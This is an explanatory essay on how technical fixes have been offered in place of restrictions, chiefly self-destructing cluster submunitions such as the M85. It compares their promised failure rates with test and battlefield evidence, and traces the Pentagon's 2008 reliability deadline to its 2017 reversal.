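# The track record of technical fixes promised in place of restrictions

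## What does it mean to offer a technical fix instead of a restriction?

A technical fix is an engineering change meant to remove a harm while the product or activity that causes it continues. A restriction is a binding limit on making, using or releasing something, from a performance standard to a ban. Governments and industries facing calls for a restriction have often offered a technical fix instead, such as bomblets that destroy themselves, landmines that deactivate themselves, or coal plants that bury their carbon dioxide. Debates about artificial intelligence now include similar offers.

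The US government made one such offer on 21 May 2008, when delegates from more than 100 countries had just begun a conference in Dublin to agree a ban on cluster munitions. These are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some submunitions fail to explode when they land, and they can kill or injure people years later. The United States had stayed out of the talks. Stephen Mull, then acting assistant secretary of state, told reporters in Washington that a ban would be impossible because the weapons "have a certain military utility". "So rather than ban them", he said, it would be much more effective to pursue "technological fixes" to make sure that the weapons were no longer viable after the fighting ended (AFP, *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological fixes'*, 2008). Nine days later, 107 countries agreed the text of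 a ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*.

Mull's offer dealt with only part of the harm. Submunitions that work as designed also kill civilians when armies fire them into places where soldiers and civilians mix. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) lists this cause of casualties alongside duds, and a better fuze would not prevent it. So a fix and a restriction can differ in scope even if the fix works.

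### Where the idea came from

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had coined Mull's phrase more than forty years earlier, in 1965. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces it through his letters and speeches. In August 1965, two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser about a possible "cheap engineering fix". Riots seemed to happen in hot weather, he reasoned, so the government could air-condition slum housing. He soon estimated that this would cost $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He admitted to a colleague that the approach was superficial and "possibly heartless". Its purpose was to make riots less likely for long enough that "more profound social changes could have a chance".

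Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, stated the idea in general terms. He argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a harmful way, so solving it by law or persuasion means changing all of them. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions, so he asked how many social problems engineers could get around without changing anyone's attitudes. One of his examples was the intrauterine device, which requires a single decision about birth control, whereas the pill requires one every day. Another was the safer car, which protects drunk drivers whom no campaign has reached. He even credited the hydrogen bomb with doing more for peace than the great religious leaders had. Johnston notes that Weinberg added the cigarette filter in a 1967 letter, arguing that fitting one was easier than persuading people to stop smoking.

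In the same essay, he conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to swap one social problem for another, and that "Technology will never replace social engineering". He made the fairly modest claim that they make hard problems less hard and, above all, "buy time" for slower social change. That last claim matters most where a restriction is at stake. But the fix may not work, so that the harm continues while everyone waits, or it may work well enough and nobody uses the time to make the social change.

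Weinberg made at least one promise with a timeframe. Some critics of American water policy wanted people to use less water. Weinberg instead proposed nuclear-powered desalination, and had "little doubt" that huge plants would appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He and Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, developed a scheme with Israeli and Egyptian engineers, but the Johnson administration did not pursue it. Johnston mentions only small nuclear desalination plants, in the Soviet Union, Japan and India.

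Mull's use of Weinberg's phrase departs from Weinberg's argument. Weinberg was comparing engineering with the work of changing millions of people's habits. The comparison favours the fix much less when the alternative is a limit on a few dozen armies or manufacturers, because a ban on a weapon also takes relatively few decisions. Governments may find those decisions very hard, but not because of the number of people involved.

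Markusson, Gjefsen and colleagues observe in *The political economy of technical fixes* that the phrase has since become mostly a term of abuse. Some critics complain that fixes work badly or have side effects, while others object that they protect whoever benefits from things as they are. The paper also cites a more useful test from Sarewitz and Nelson, who see a place for technical fixes. On their view, a fix suits a problem when it acts on a clear link between cause and effect, has verifiable and uncontested effects, and builds on existing technical knowledge. A timer that blows up an unexploded bomblet does well on this test, at least in theory, but air-conditioning a city to prevent riots does not.

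### Four forms of the offer

An exemption frees a product from a restriction because the product has the fix. The Dublin treaty bans cluster munitions but exempts weapons with nine or fewer submunitions if each submunition has, among other features, an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. The first blows up the submunition if it has not already exploded, and the second disables it when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out.

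A dated deferral postpones a restriction until a set date, by which the fix is supposed to exist. In June 2008, for example, the Pentagon ruled that after 2018 its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, but it reversed the rule in 2017.

In a conditional commitment, a government or company promises to accept a restriction if engineers first meet a stated condition. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, made such a commitment in May 1998 about the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines. He wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy that the United States would sign by 2006 "if we succeed in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy*). By the end of that month, 126 countries had already signed (Leklem 1998, *U.S. Pledges to Sign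 APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First*).

A weakened target requires less now on the assumption that the fix will arrive later. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, give the example of carbon capture and storage (CCS), which separates carbon dioxide from exhaust or process gas and stores it underground. In the early 2000s, climate modellers included CCS in their scenarios, which let them project a slower decline in coal power, even though CCS had got little further than research facilities.

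The forms differ most in what happens if the engineers fail. Under a dated deferral, the restriction takes effect anyway unless someone moves the date. Under a conditional commitment, failure cancels the restriction, so a government that would rather keep its mines loses nothing by failing. Berger's wording also left open what would count as "suitable" and who would decide. An exempt weapon stays in the arsenal until someone shows that its safety features fail in real use. With a weakened target, the shortfall can go unnoticed the longest, because the extra carbon dioxide is in the air before anyone finds out that the capture plants have not been built.

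In technology forcing, legislators first set a binding limit that existing technology cannot meet, and industry then has to develop technology that can. The research group Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American case. The act set emission standards that no technology at the time could meet. When an electric utility later challenged Missouri's sulfur dioxide limit as infeasible, the Supreme Court answered in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976) that Congress had meant such complaints to be irrelevant to the federal regulator's review of a state's plan. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (2011) quotes the court on the act's "technology-forcing character".

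A technology-forcing law and a dated deferral can look almost identical. Both set a standard that nobody can meet yet and a date when it takes effect. The Pentagon's requirement for 2018 even allowed no waivers. The two differ in whether the deadline is enforced when the technology is late, and often nobody can tell until the deadline arrives.

### Four questions for every case

An offer of a technical fix contains a prediction, which makes it possible to check. Four questions do most of the work:

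1. Was the fix built by the promised date?
2. Did it meet its target in tests?
3. Did it meet its target in use?
4. Did the postponed restriction follow?

A fix's test performance (how it does in official trials) often differs from its field performance (how it does in real use), so the two need to be assessed separately. Trials of submunitions can leave out many of the conditions that cause failures in war. The Congressional Research Service lists mud, soft ground, trees, air temperature and the age of the weapon among the things that affect whether a submunition explodes. Some manufacturers claim a failure rate (the share of submunitions that do not work as designed and stay on the ground) of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10% to 30%. For every 100,000 submunitions, that is 2,000 to 5,000 duds compared with 10,000 to 30,000. Some of this gap may come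 from how the duds were counted, since the two groups were not necessarily counting the same weapons, and clearance teams go where the duds are. Even so, a manufacturer's figure is not enough to establish a weapon's field performance.

Test results apply best beyond the test conditions when engineers understand what causes them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, uses car crash tests as an example. Engineers can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of how speed and construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models. A model may therefore look safe on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and still behave unsafely in daily use, and nobody can reliably put a limit on that risk.

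The other answers can also differ from one another. A fix may arrive ten years late but work well, or arrive on time and pass its trials but work poorly in the field. It may also never arrive, for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Weinberg's giant desalination plants, for example, needed public money that the White House did not seek.

Whether the restriction followed is the hardest of the four questions to interpret. A "no" can mean that the fix worked in use and may have made the restriction unnecessary, or that the fix failed and the public got neither. For exemptions, the general restriction is already in force, so the question is whether anyone closed the exemption once the exempt product turned out to be unsafe.

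### A failed fix and a delay caused by a promise

If a fix misses its date, no restriction follows, and the harm goes on, the promise may still have made no difference. To show that the promise delayed a restriction, somebody has to show what would have happened without it, and sometimes the outcome would have been much the same.

Mull opposed the ban mainly because American forces relied on cluster munitions in their defence strategy, which would have been true even if nobody had thought of a self-destructing bomblet. Bent Wigotski, a Danish delegate in Dublin, told the Arms Control Association that countries with more than 90% of the world's stockpiles had no intention of joining the treaty. The United States would probably have stayed out even without a fix to offer. Stronger evidence that a promise delayed a restriction would be a case where the restriction was close to passing and officials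 cited the coming fix when they dropped it. A comparison with a similar country that had no such promise and acted sooner would also help.

Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in climate policy, where the worry is that the prospect of removing carbon dioxide from the air later will slow emissions cuts now, but they disagree about what they have found. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviews the dispute. It reports that the effect is commonly recognised in modelled scenarios, but that conclusions about the real world depend on whether researchers study individuals or the wider political and economic setting. It favours the wider view and a broader idea of what counts as evidence. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* (Markusson, Buck and colleagues) introduces a set of European case studies that take a similar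 approach. It argues that delay can emerge from the actions of many companies and officials without any of them intending it, and that it is hard to isolate as a piece of evidence. That may well be how delay works, but it also makes the claim very hard to disprove, which is a reason to ask for more than a missed deadline before accepting it in any particular case.

An accusation of bad faith needs separate evidence. McLaren and Markusson think climate technology promises have repeatedly excused inaction, yet they accept that scientists and modellers may make such promises in good faith and that the delay may become visible only in hindsight. Lamb (2020), in *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action*, lists "technological optimism" among twelve common arguments for delay, but likewise warns that people who repeat these arguments do not always want delay.

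A record of what the people making the promise knew at the time, and of how hard they tried, would help settle the matter. On landmines, for instance, Clinton said in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that his government had budgeted $970 million to find alternatives. A budget of that size is decent evidence of a real effort, but much weaker evidence that the Pentagon would have given up its mines if the effort had succeeded.

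## Did self-destructing submunitions fail as rarely as promised?

The best test of the self-destruct idea is the M85, a bomblet made by the state-owned company Israel Military Industries. The company designed it to reduce the high failure rates of three older American types, the M42, M46 and M77. Rapoport (2006), in *Israel opted for cheaper, unsafe cluster bombs in Lebanon war*, writes that it did so because unexploded bomblets had injured Israeli soldiers. By 2002, well before the Dublin conference, the company had made more than 60 million M85s, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*.

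The M85's maker put its failure rate below 1%. That figure mattered in 2007 because some of the more than 90 countries working towards the Dublin treaty wanted to exempt any bomblet that had a self-destruct mechanism, or that failed less often than a ceiling such as 1%. Governments and manufacturers widely regarded the M85 as the best of its kind, and it was the only self-destructing bomblet that anyone had documented in combat. If it could not stay under the ceiling in the field, similar bomblets probably could not either.

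In *M85* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined whether self-destructing submunitions failed as rarely as promised. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern was a policy adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears unexploded weapons and was campaigning for a ban.

### How an M85 arms and fires

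An M85 is a metal cylinder about 4 cm wide that weighs just under 300 grams. The artillery shell used in Lebanon carries 49 of them in stacks, and the fuze of each bomblet sits inside the hollow base of the next. The bomblet has to stay inert while soldiers store, load and fire it, and then make itself ready to explode (or "arm") during a fall of a few seconds. King and colleagues describe the sequence and its faults:

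1. A time fuze in the shell's nose fires a small charge 400 to 600 metres above the ground, which pushes the bomblets out of the back of the shell. If the crew sets this fuze wrongly, the shell may open too low or hit the ground whole. Even in a normal ejection, one bomblet can lever against its neighbour and crimp the neighbour's fuze.
2. The bomblet keeps the spin of the shell. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, which frees the slide, a small bar that carries the detonator. Too little spin leaves the slide locked, while too much can bend the tab that holds the pin's spring in place.
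3. A clip falls away and a ribbon unfurls. Its drag turns the bomblet nose-down and unscrews the striker, whose point has been holding the slide. The clip can stick, and the ribbon can tangle, tear off or knot itself to another one.
4. The slide moves across until the detonator sits under the striker, and locks there. The bomblet is now armed. As the slide moves, a small hammer on it swings round and lights the self-destruct device, which is a slow-burning fuse. A crimped fuze body traps the slide, and sometimes the slide comes off altogether.
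5. When the bomblet lands, the striker drops onto the detonator and sets off the main charge. Mud, snow or thick plants can cushion the landing too much for this to happen.
6. If the bomblet has not exploded, the slow-burning fuse should set off the detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing. The fuse can go out early, or the detonator can be faulty.

The M85's backup self-destruct device shares most of its weak points with the main fuze. Neither can work until the bomblet has armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 faults that can interrupt arming, any of which disables both devices. The two also share one detonator, so a bad detonator disables both as well. The backup can therefore set off only a bomblet that armed properly and has a working detonator but did not go off on landing.

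Norwegian tests in 2006 showed how rarely that situation arises on a test range. The army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85s, and sensors recorded each explosion so the testers could tell which device had caused it. The self-destruct device set off only 26 bomblets. Another 104 did not explode, and 95 of those had never armed. So the backup had a chance to work in just 35 cases (the 26 successes and the 9 armed duds), and it worked in 74% of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. Even a perfect backup would have left the 95 unarmed duds, a failure rate of 1.01%.

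According to Human Rights Watch, the British defence ministry had passed on a much better figure from the maker's trials, that 97% of armed bomblets would have a working self-destruct device. The sample is small, but a device that works 97% of the time would almost never fail nine times in 35.

### What the official tests could support

Norway had trusted the 1% figure more than most. In July 2004 its government told a UN weapons meeting that it had set a 1% limit on duds for every munition, climate and terrain. The press then reported on tests from 2005, in which British M85s fired on a Norwegian range had failed 2.3% of the time and Norway's own 2.04%. The defence minister ordered the larger tests of 2006. When these found a failure rate of 1.11%, the government extended its existing moratorium on the stockpile.

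Britain's defence ministry had results from two sets of its own tests. In acceptance tests, which an army runs before it takes delivery, 22 of 2,940 bomblets failed (0.7%). In the 2005 firing in Norway, 197 of 8,575 failed (2.3%). The ministry pooled the two results and quoted a failure rate of 1.9%. King and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because mixing a bad result with a good one can bring the combined rate under a limit.

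A tester can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence if 299 bomblets explode without a single failure. About six shells hold that many M85s. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, each bomblet would work with a probability of 0.99, and *n* bomblets in a row would all work with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. A weapon that failed 1% of the time or more would therefore pass such a test less than one time in twenty. One failure raises the requirement to 473 bomblets, and three raise it to 773.

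By this standard, nobody had shown that the M85 met the promised failure rate of below 1%, even on a test range. A sample of 10,000 bomblets can include at most 83 duds to support that claim, and Norway found 104 in a slightly smaller sample. Britain recorded 22 failures in 2,940, or about 0.75%, but a weapon with a true failure rate of 1% would do that well by chance about one time in ten.

Still, the M85 came fairly close to the promised failure rate in these tests. If it had left only 1% or 2% duds in war, it would have been a large improvement on its predecessors.

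### What clearance teams found in Lebanon

Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. The Mine Action Coordination Centre put the total at about four million bomblets, most of them older American types. M85s made up a much smaller share, and Israel did not disclose how many it fired or where they fell.

King and colleagues therefore estimated the failure rate from what remained on the ground. Each shell leaves behind an empty casing, a base part, a metal plate and often a crater, so a careful search can show how many shells opened over a site. Each shell held 49 bomblets, so multiplying the number of shells by 49 gives the number of bomblets, and clearance workers count the duds. The researchers began with 107 places where someone had found either M85s or a near-identical Israeli bomblet without a self-destruct device. They confirmed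 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the surface and then the soil, down to 20 cm. Three sites yielded enough evidence to calculate a failure rate.

The researchers counted in ways that favoured the weapon. They left out every shell that had opened too low or not at all, although duds from such shells are just as dangerous to a farmer. Near the village of Bafliyah, three of the four shells had misfired like this and scattered 43 duds from 147 bomblets, so the site's official rate comes from the fourth shell alone. At one of the two sites near Aytarun, the researchers assumed that four shells had opened, though they thought three more likely. They also left out three duds that Lebanese soldiers said they had removed, because nobody could confirm where those had been.

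| Test or site | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's claim | not stated | not stated | under 1% |
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British stock fired in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stock, 2006, smaller propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian stock, 2006, larger propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
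| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site near Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together had 42 duds among at most 392 bomblets, or a little under 11%. The sample is small, and the highest figure is based on six duds from one shell.

King and colleagues also acknowledge a selection problem in a footnote, which is that a place entered their list because somebody had found duds there. If M85s failed 1% of the time, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the researchers might never hear of them. The failure rate at the listed sites may well be higher than average. Another charity, the Mines Advisory Group, estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3% at a different site, but it had done only limited clearance there and expected a full search to find more duds.

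However, the choice of sites cannot explain these findings if the true failure rate was 1%. At that rate, roughly one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, and the team found such a shell after looking closely at a handful of sites. King and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate an average for all of Lebanon. They have good evidence for a rate of around 10% at these sites, but weaker evidence that it held everywhere.

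The M85 still failed less often than the bomblets it was meant to replace. The coordination centre thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all types in Lebanon combined. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* reports that clearance staff put the rate for the M42 and M46 at 20% or more. On those figures, the M85 left perhaps half as many duds per bomblet.

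King and colleagues could not say how much of this improvement came from the self-destruct device, because the M85 also differed from the older types in design, age and build quality. The Norwegian tests suggest that better construction accounted for most of it, at least on hard ground, where the M85 would have failed 1.38% of the time without the device. American test reports give failure rates of 3% to 14% for the M42 and M46, according to Human Rights Watch.

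### Iraq in 2003, and the Israeli reply

The British Army had already fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. Commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail, as in the acceptance tests, which would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian military bomb disposal expert who worked in the area, recalled finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. That implies a failure rate of 4% to 8%, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds. King and colleagues treat his recollection as anecdotal because nobody kept systematic records.

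They also cite a worrying observation by Human Rights Watch that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into using the weapon with less care. If that is right, a safer bomblet can lead an army to fire more of them, or to fire them closer to homes, which would undo some of the benefit. The evidence for this is thin, but failure rates would not measure the effect.

Israeli defence officials did not really contest the M85 findings. The Israeli news site Ynet reported after the treaty negotiations that they disputed the UN's estimate that 30% to 40% of all the bomblets in Lebanon had failed. They put the overall figure below 15% and blamed old American stock, on which the army had relied almost entirely at the start of the war. Their remedy was to switch to the M85. Its maker still claimed a dud rate of less than 1%, a year after the field study had found about 10%.

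The officials had a point about the American stock. Israel had used a lot of it and went to war mostly without self-destructing M85s, although Israeli industry had been producing them for years and an Israeli company was exporting them. A defence source told Rapoport that this was because American military aid paid for American bomblets, whereas M85s, at about $10 each, would have come out of the army's own budget.

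### Why the tests looked better than the war

The Norwegian range is a gently sloping field of sand and gravel. Bomblets land hard there, so the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct device is rarely needed. On soft or overgrown ground, the impact fuze fails more often, so more bomblets depend on the self-destruct device, which failed about a quarter of the times it was needed.

Testers have tried to imitate field conditions, but not always successfully. In 1999 the Norwegians planted spruce trees on the range, found no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation made no difference. Olive trees in Lebanon later caught a large number. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day because the noise of strong wind interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions. Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze management office, told experts in 2007 that end-product tests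 "cannot economically consider all use conditions" and that nothing adequately substitutes for real ageing. The campaigner Simon Conway told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that weapons with such "technical fixes" always work in "pristine testing areas", but that Lebanon was full of self-destructing bomblets that had failed.

Soft ground cannot explain most of the gap, though. The soil at the three Lebanese sites was mainly hard and stony, and King and colleagues call the conditions favourable. The weather was good, the army had stored its shells properly, and the gun crews were professionals who were not under fire.

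Spin may account for part of the difference. The M85 needs spin to arm, but too much damages the fuze. In Norway the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 1.47% when crews used a larger propellant charge, and failures increased noticeably once the shell spun faster than about 160 turns per second. The Norwegian guns could reach a muzzle velocity of 791 metres per second. Israel also has longer-barrelled guns of a kind that can reach 930, which spins the shell at more than 200 turns per second. The Israeli army has not said which charges it used in Lebanon, but crews usually fire this type of shell with large ones.

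Age is another possible explanation. The M85s in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old, while the Norwegian ones were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubt that this mattered much for well-kept ammunition. But Springer warned that slow-burning fuses are especially sensitive to ageing, and the Lebanese duds fit that warning to some extent. About half of them were armed, compared with fewer than one in ten in the Norwegian tests, so the impact fuze and the self-destruct backup both failed on roughly 5% of all bomblets in Lebanon. If the backup worked three times out of four, as it had in Norway, the impact fuze must have failed on about one bomblet in five. A lower failure rate for the impact fuze would imply a higher one for the backup.

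Some owners of M85s argued that their versions were different. Switzerland, for instance, pointed to technical changes it had made. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure they had found, many of which result from packing dozens of small, delicate devices into one spinning shell.

### The dispute over "hazardous" duds

Some manufacturers and governments preferred to measure the "hazardous" or "dangerous" dud rate, which counts only the duds that are armed. Norwegian People's Aid shows the effect with an invented test of 5,000 bomblets that leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7%. In UN weapons talks in 2007, Germany proposed to stop the use of bomblets with a dangerous dud rate of 1% or more, which would still have allowed the bomblet in this example.

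In a letter to an Australian Senate committee in February 2007, Israel Military Industries claimed a failure rate of 0.06% for the M85 submunition, counting only armed duds. The company compared this with the rates of 20% to 40% that the UN had reported for American submunitions, but the UN's figures covered all duds, armed or not.

The maker's figure of 0.06% for armed duds is also doubtful. Norway's tests left 9 armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, or about 0.10%, and Britain's acceptance tests left 6 among 2,940, or about 0.20%. In Lebanon the equivalent rate was around 5%, more than 80 times the maker's figure. To support 0.06% at 95% confidence, testers would need to check 4,992 bomblets and find no armed duds, or 7,905 and find only one.

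The Australian committee was considering a bill to ban cluster munitions, and the company urged it to spare new bomblets with very low failure rates. In the Parliament of Australia's *Main findings*, the committee judged the bill's definition too broad, partly because it ignored designs meant to leave fewer duds. This is only weak evidence that a technical promise held back a restriction, because the committee relied mostly on the Australian defence department, which was buying a different kind of weapon, with perhaps two to ten guided submunitions. King and colleagues excluded such weapons from their criticism. The committee also expected that civilians would probably need further protection, even with self-destruct devices.

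One can reasonably argue for treating armed and unarmed duds differently. In an armed M85, the detonator lies directly under the striker, so a knock should set off an armed dud more easily than an unarmed one. The maker also said that a safety mechanism kept people from arming an unarmed dud by hand.

Norway's defence scientists expected to confirm this when they tested the unarmed duds from the 2006 firings. They put each one in a cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate transport and rough handling. Eighteen of 93 M85s exploded, as did 14 of 40 bomblets of a German type, and the explosions destroyed 32 mixers. The scientists also dropped duds from 12 metres onto a steel floor, which set off only 2.4% of the M85s. In a separate experiment with inert bomblets, a single light hammer blow sometimes armed one.

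Four out of five M85s survived half an hour in a cement mixer, which is a severe test. An unarmed dud may well be less dangerous than an armed one, although the scientists did not put armed duds through the same tests. But the tests ruled out the assumption behind the "hazardous dud rate", that an unarmed dud poses no danger and need not be counted. A child who picks one up may also open the small tab that holds the locking pin, which leaves the bomblet free to arm.

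The self-destruct design also makes duds harder and more dangerous to clear. A disposal expert can often make an armed M42, M46 or M77 safer by pushing its slide back by hand. This is impossible with the M85 because its slide locks in place. The M85 also has two firing devices, which give it more ways to explode by accident.

### What a 1% failure rate would leave behind

A shell with 49 bomblets leaves an average of about 0.5 duds if 1% fail and about five if 10% fail. Armies fire such shells by the thousand, so even a 1% failure rate leaves many duds. In a preface to the September 2025 re-release of Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), the charity's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, estimated that southern Lebanon would still have had roughly 40,000 duds in 2006 if all the bomblets used there had met the 1% target.

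At the coordination centre's figure of 25%, the same four million bomblets left about a million duds. A fix that worked as promised would have prevented about 96% of them, but would still have left tens of thousands in people's fields and olive groves. Johansen compares cluster missiles with a version that carries a single warhead. At a 10% failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles leave 50 duds, whereas 500 cluster missiles with 950 bomblets each leave 47,500.

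The 1% target may have had little to do with how many unexploded submunitions a village can tolerate. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action, who edited the 2007 study, suspected that producers and armies had settled on 1% because it was about the lowest failure rate they could achieve in tests.

Østern (2025) recalls in *M85 study revisited* that the negotiators in Dublin did not exempt bomblets merely for having a self-destruct device. But when Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it would leave the treaty, it cited "significant advancements" in the technology and said it would adopt weapons with better safety and self-destruct features. Østern replies that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the main findings about the M85.

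Israel also has newer designs. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israel had again used cluster munitions in southern Lebanon, a report that Human Rights Watch's *Hezbollah's Use of Cluster Munitions* (2026) also notes. Specialists for the Open Source Munitions Portal (2025) identified one of the munitions as the M999, a shell that reportedly carries only nine bomblets. The defence company Elbit Systems produced it in 2019. Elbit had bought the M85's maker at the end of 2018 and announced that it would stop producing cluster munitions, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

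Carrying fewer bomblets is a more dependable improvement than a better fuze, because it limits the damage even if the fuze fails more often than promised. At a 10% failure rate, a shell with nine bomblets leaves about one dud instead of five. According to B92, Israeli media have relayed a claimed failure rate of 0.01% for the other new weapon, the Ra'am Eitan. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would have to fire about 30,000 bomblets without a dud.

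## Were unreliable cluster munitions replaced by the promised date?

The United States first promised to solve the dud problem seven years before Mull's briefing. In January 2001 William Cohen, then secretary of defense, ordered that any submunition reaching a production decision from fiscal year 2005 onwards must fail less than 1% of the time, according to the chronology in Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010). The order did not apply to the existing stockpile. US forces dropped cluster munitions on Afghanistan later that year and used them in Iraq in 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service, the army kept buying one type of cluster rocket until December 2008, when it decided to stop because up to 5% of the submunitions were duds.

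### Ten years to replace the old stock

Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, set a deadline for the old weapons too, in a memo he signed on 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted its ban. After 2018, US forces were to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, they needed approval to use less reliable types from a combatant commander, a senior officer who runs US operations in a region. The services also had to remove all but a tiny fraction of their cluster munitions from active stock by the end of 2018, according to Human Rights Watch. The Obama administration kept the policy.

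The army made the most progress by giving up on bomblets. It developed a rocket warhead that throws out one large cloud of shrapnel, and by 2016 it was spending $1.3 billion to replace its old M26 cluster rockets with rockets that carry it. According to an explainer on the Pentagon's 2017 policy by The War Zone, a military news site, the new warhead works against troops and trucks but does little damage to tanks, and it covers a smaller area, so crews have to fire more rockets.

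Work on safer bomblets went more slowly. The navy was designing an artillery shell in which a single electric current would arm all the bomblets at once. The army was working on another, with several fuzes and a self-destruct timer. Both projects were still in research and development in late 2017.

The Pentagon had one cluster munition that it said met the 1% limit, the air-dropped CBU-105, whose submunitions use infrared sensors to find vehicles. A Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen, where observers collected evidence against that claim. Its maker, Textron, announced in August 2016 that it would stop production, citing lower American demand and trouble getting approval for exports. That left no American factory making a cluster munition that met the limit.

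On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the limit was due to take effect, deputy defense secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline. Commanders could now approve the old weapons in extreme situations to meet immediate wartime needs. Shanahan wrote that several years of budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems" and that potential enemies had developed new ways to limit American power. He also argued that the United States needed the existing arsenal for a possible war with North Korea. This concern was serious, since most of the cluster munitions that American forces kept ready overseas were in or near South Korea.

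The Pentagon's candid admission of underinvestment is awkward because the department had set the deadline itself and then gave the lack of replacements as a reason to drop it. Its spending was constrained, however, by a cap that Congress had placed on defence spending for part of the period. Senior officials told Human Rights Watch that the date had been "an aspirational goal", although the rule had no waivers.

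Shanahan's policy replaced the fixed deadline with a condition. The old weapons leave the stockpile only when the services have enough new ones to meet the commanders' requirements, which gives the officers who want the weapons a large say in when the old ones are removed.

He also loosened the standard for new purchases. A weapon can now qualify without meeting the 1% limit if it has "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. According to The War Zone, a system that disarms or destroys a bomblet within 15 minutes is enough. M85 bomblets had a device meant to do this within seconds, but around 10% of them still failed at the sites King and colleagues studied in Lebanon.

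The 2008 policy did reduce the stockpile. By August 2017 the Pentagon had destroyed about 3.7 million cluster munitions containing 406.7 million submunitions, and had set aside another 324.3 million submunitions for destruction. The members of the Dublin treaty had together destroyed about 175 million submunitions by then. So the largest reduction took place outside the treaty, under a policy that promised a fix. It is unclear how much useful weaponry the Pentagon gave up, because it described the weapons it had set aside as "excess and obsolete".

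Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy had tried to write the 1% limit into law in April 2017, but their bill did not pass. The limit existed only in a departmental memo, so Shanahan could remove it with another memo.

### The old shells go to Ukraine

Since 2009, Congress's annual spending laws have banned the transfer of cluster munitions abroad unless no more than 1% of the submunitions remain unexploded "after arming" across the conditions in which an army would use them. This is stricter than a test-range standard because it covers field conditions. But read literally, "after arming" excludes submunitions that never arm. In Norway's 2006 tests of the M85, that would have removed 95 of the 104 duds from the count.

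On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155 mm cluster shells from the old American stockpile. Miller, Copp and Baldor (2023) noted in *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine* that more than two-thirds of NATO's members had banned such weapons. Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, said that the shells had a dud rate of no more than 2.35%. An army study in 2000 had found rates of up to 14% for bomblets of this general type. The Stimson Center pointed out that even the lowest estimates were above the export limit. The president bypassed the limit using a legal power that covers aid he considers vital to American security.

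The administration's main reason was a shortage of ordinary shells. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States would send cluster shells until it could make enough ordinary ones, which might take months. The United States made at least seven transfers, the last in October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

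Ukraine had asked for the shells to defend its own territory, where Kahl said Russia had probably already fired tens of millions of submunitions. That is a reasonable argument for sending them, but they were available partly because the Pentagon had dropped its deadline. The 2008 policy would have removed them from active stock by the end of 2018, although some might still have been waiting for destruction in 2023.

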